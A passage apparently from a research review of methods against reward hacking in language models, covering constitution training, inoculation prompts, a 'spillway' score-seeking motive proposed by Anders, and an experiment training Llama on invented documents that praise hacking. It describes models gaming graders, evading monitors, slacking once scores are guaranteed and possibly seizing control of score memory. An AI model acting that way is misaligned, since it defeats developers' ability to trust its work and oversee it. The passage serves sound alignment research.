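The constitution didn't prevent reward hacking on coding tasks either. Continuing to reward answers that followed the constitution made no difference, although those rewards came from single questions and the hacking took place in longer tasks. On one set of coding problems, monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' hacks. However, on simple writing tasks with obvious scoring flaws, these models hacked about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

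The experiment used one small model and deliberately rewarded violations, but it shows why developers might prefer to permit an exploit that they can't remove. A model rewarded for breaking a rule may learn to argue its way around rules, and it has less need to do so if the exploit is permitted.

### Giving reward hacking a harmless motive

Inoculation is meant to credit rewarded exploits to following instructions. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Anders proposes crediting them instead to a score-seeking motivation that developers have designed to be safe. A spillway is the channel that carries excess water past a dam.

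Before reinforcement learning, developers would use invented documents, example reasoning or a written specification to teach the model to want a high score on its current task. When a flawed grader rewarded an exploit, the update would ideally strengthen this desire rather than a more dangerous one, such as a desire for long-term power. Once the model was in use, developers would truthfully tell it that it would receive the maximum score unless it behaved dangerously. It would then have no reason to hack, and its other motives could guide its work.

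This approach accepts a proximal reading, but the model should want the best score under the scoring rule it believes applies, not a high number in a particular computer's memory. Anders compares such a model to a student who takes pride in work that meets the teacher's standards even if the teacher records the wrong grade. If the model wanted the stored number, a promise of full marks would not satisfy it, and it might try to seize control of the memory.

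The proposal works only if the model believes what developers tell it about scores and its good motives survive training. A desire for high scores could produce every rewarded answer by itself, including the good ones, and might displace the motives that were supposed to take over later. The model might also stop trying hard once extra effort couldn't improve its score. If it had learned to hack by reflex, promising it full marks wouldn't change its behavior.

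Anders presents the spillway as a second layer of protection alongside inoculation, which could fail if the model stops responding to a prompt that always recommends hacking. The proposal included no experimental results, but Jose and Stastny tested one part of it. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. After training, the model's answers endorsed hacking, including its own, and defended this view when challenged.

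After learning to hack, the model trained on the documents became more misaligned than hacking models that had not been trained on them. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views made those views more common after the same training. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations but do not easily replace existing ones. A spillway would need to both link hacking to a harmless desire for high scores and weaken its link to bad character.

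### What an inoculated model has learned

The evidence for inoculation mostly shows that it limits where bad behaviour appears, and doesn't show that a model has learned to value the task. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* similarly describes the method as cutting the connection between the model's behaviour in use and the flawed part of its training reward.

A reward-seeker could behave exactly like the inoculated model in *Countdown-Code*. A prompt stating that only the tests matter accurately describes a flawed grader, so a reward-seeker would hack when given that prompt. Without it, the reward-seeker might expect a stricter grader and solve the problem. Recontextualisation has the same limitation, because a model that answers honestly under a permissive prompt may have learned that graders reward honesty under that prompt too.

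Comparing grader gaps could help separate these possibilities. Rewarding exploits widened the gap in the models that Redwood Research trained. Researchers could repeat that training with an inoculation prompt, then measure the gap with the prompt removed, with it restored, and with similarly worded prompts. If the gap no longer widened under any of these conditions, inoculation would have prevented the exploits from strengthening the tendency to please graders. A gap that stayed small only under the default prompt could mean that the tendency still appears when the model sees the inoculation prompt or something like it.
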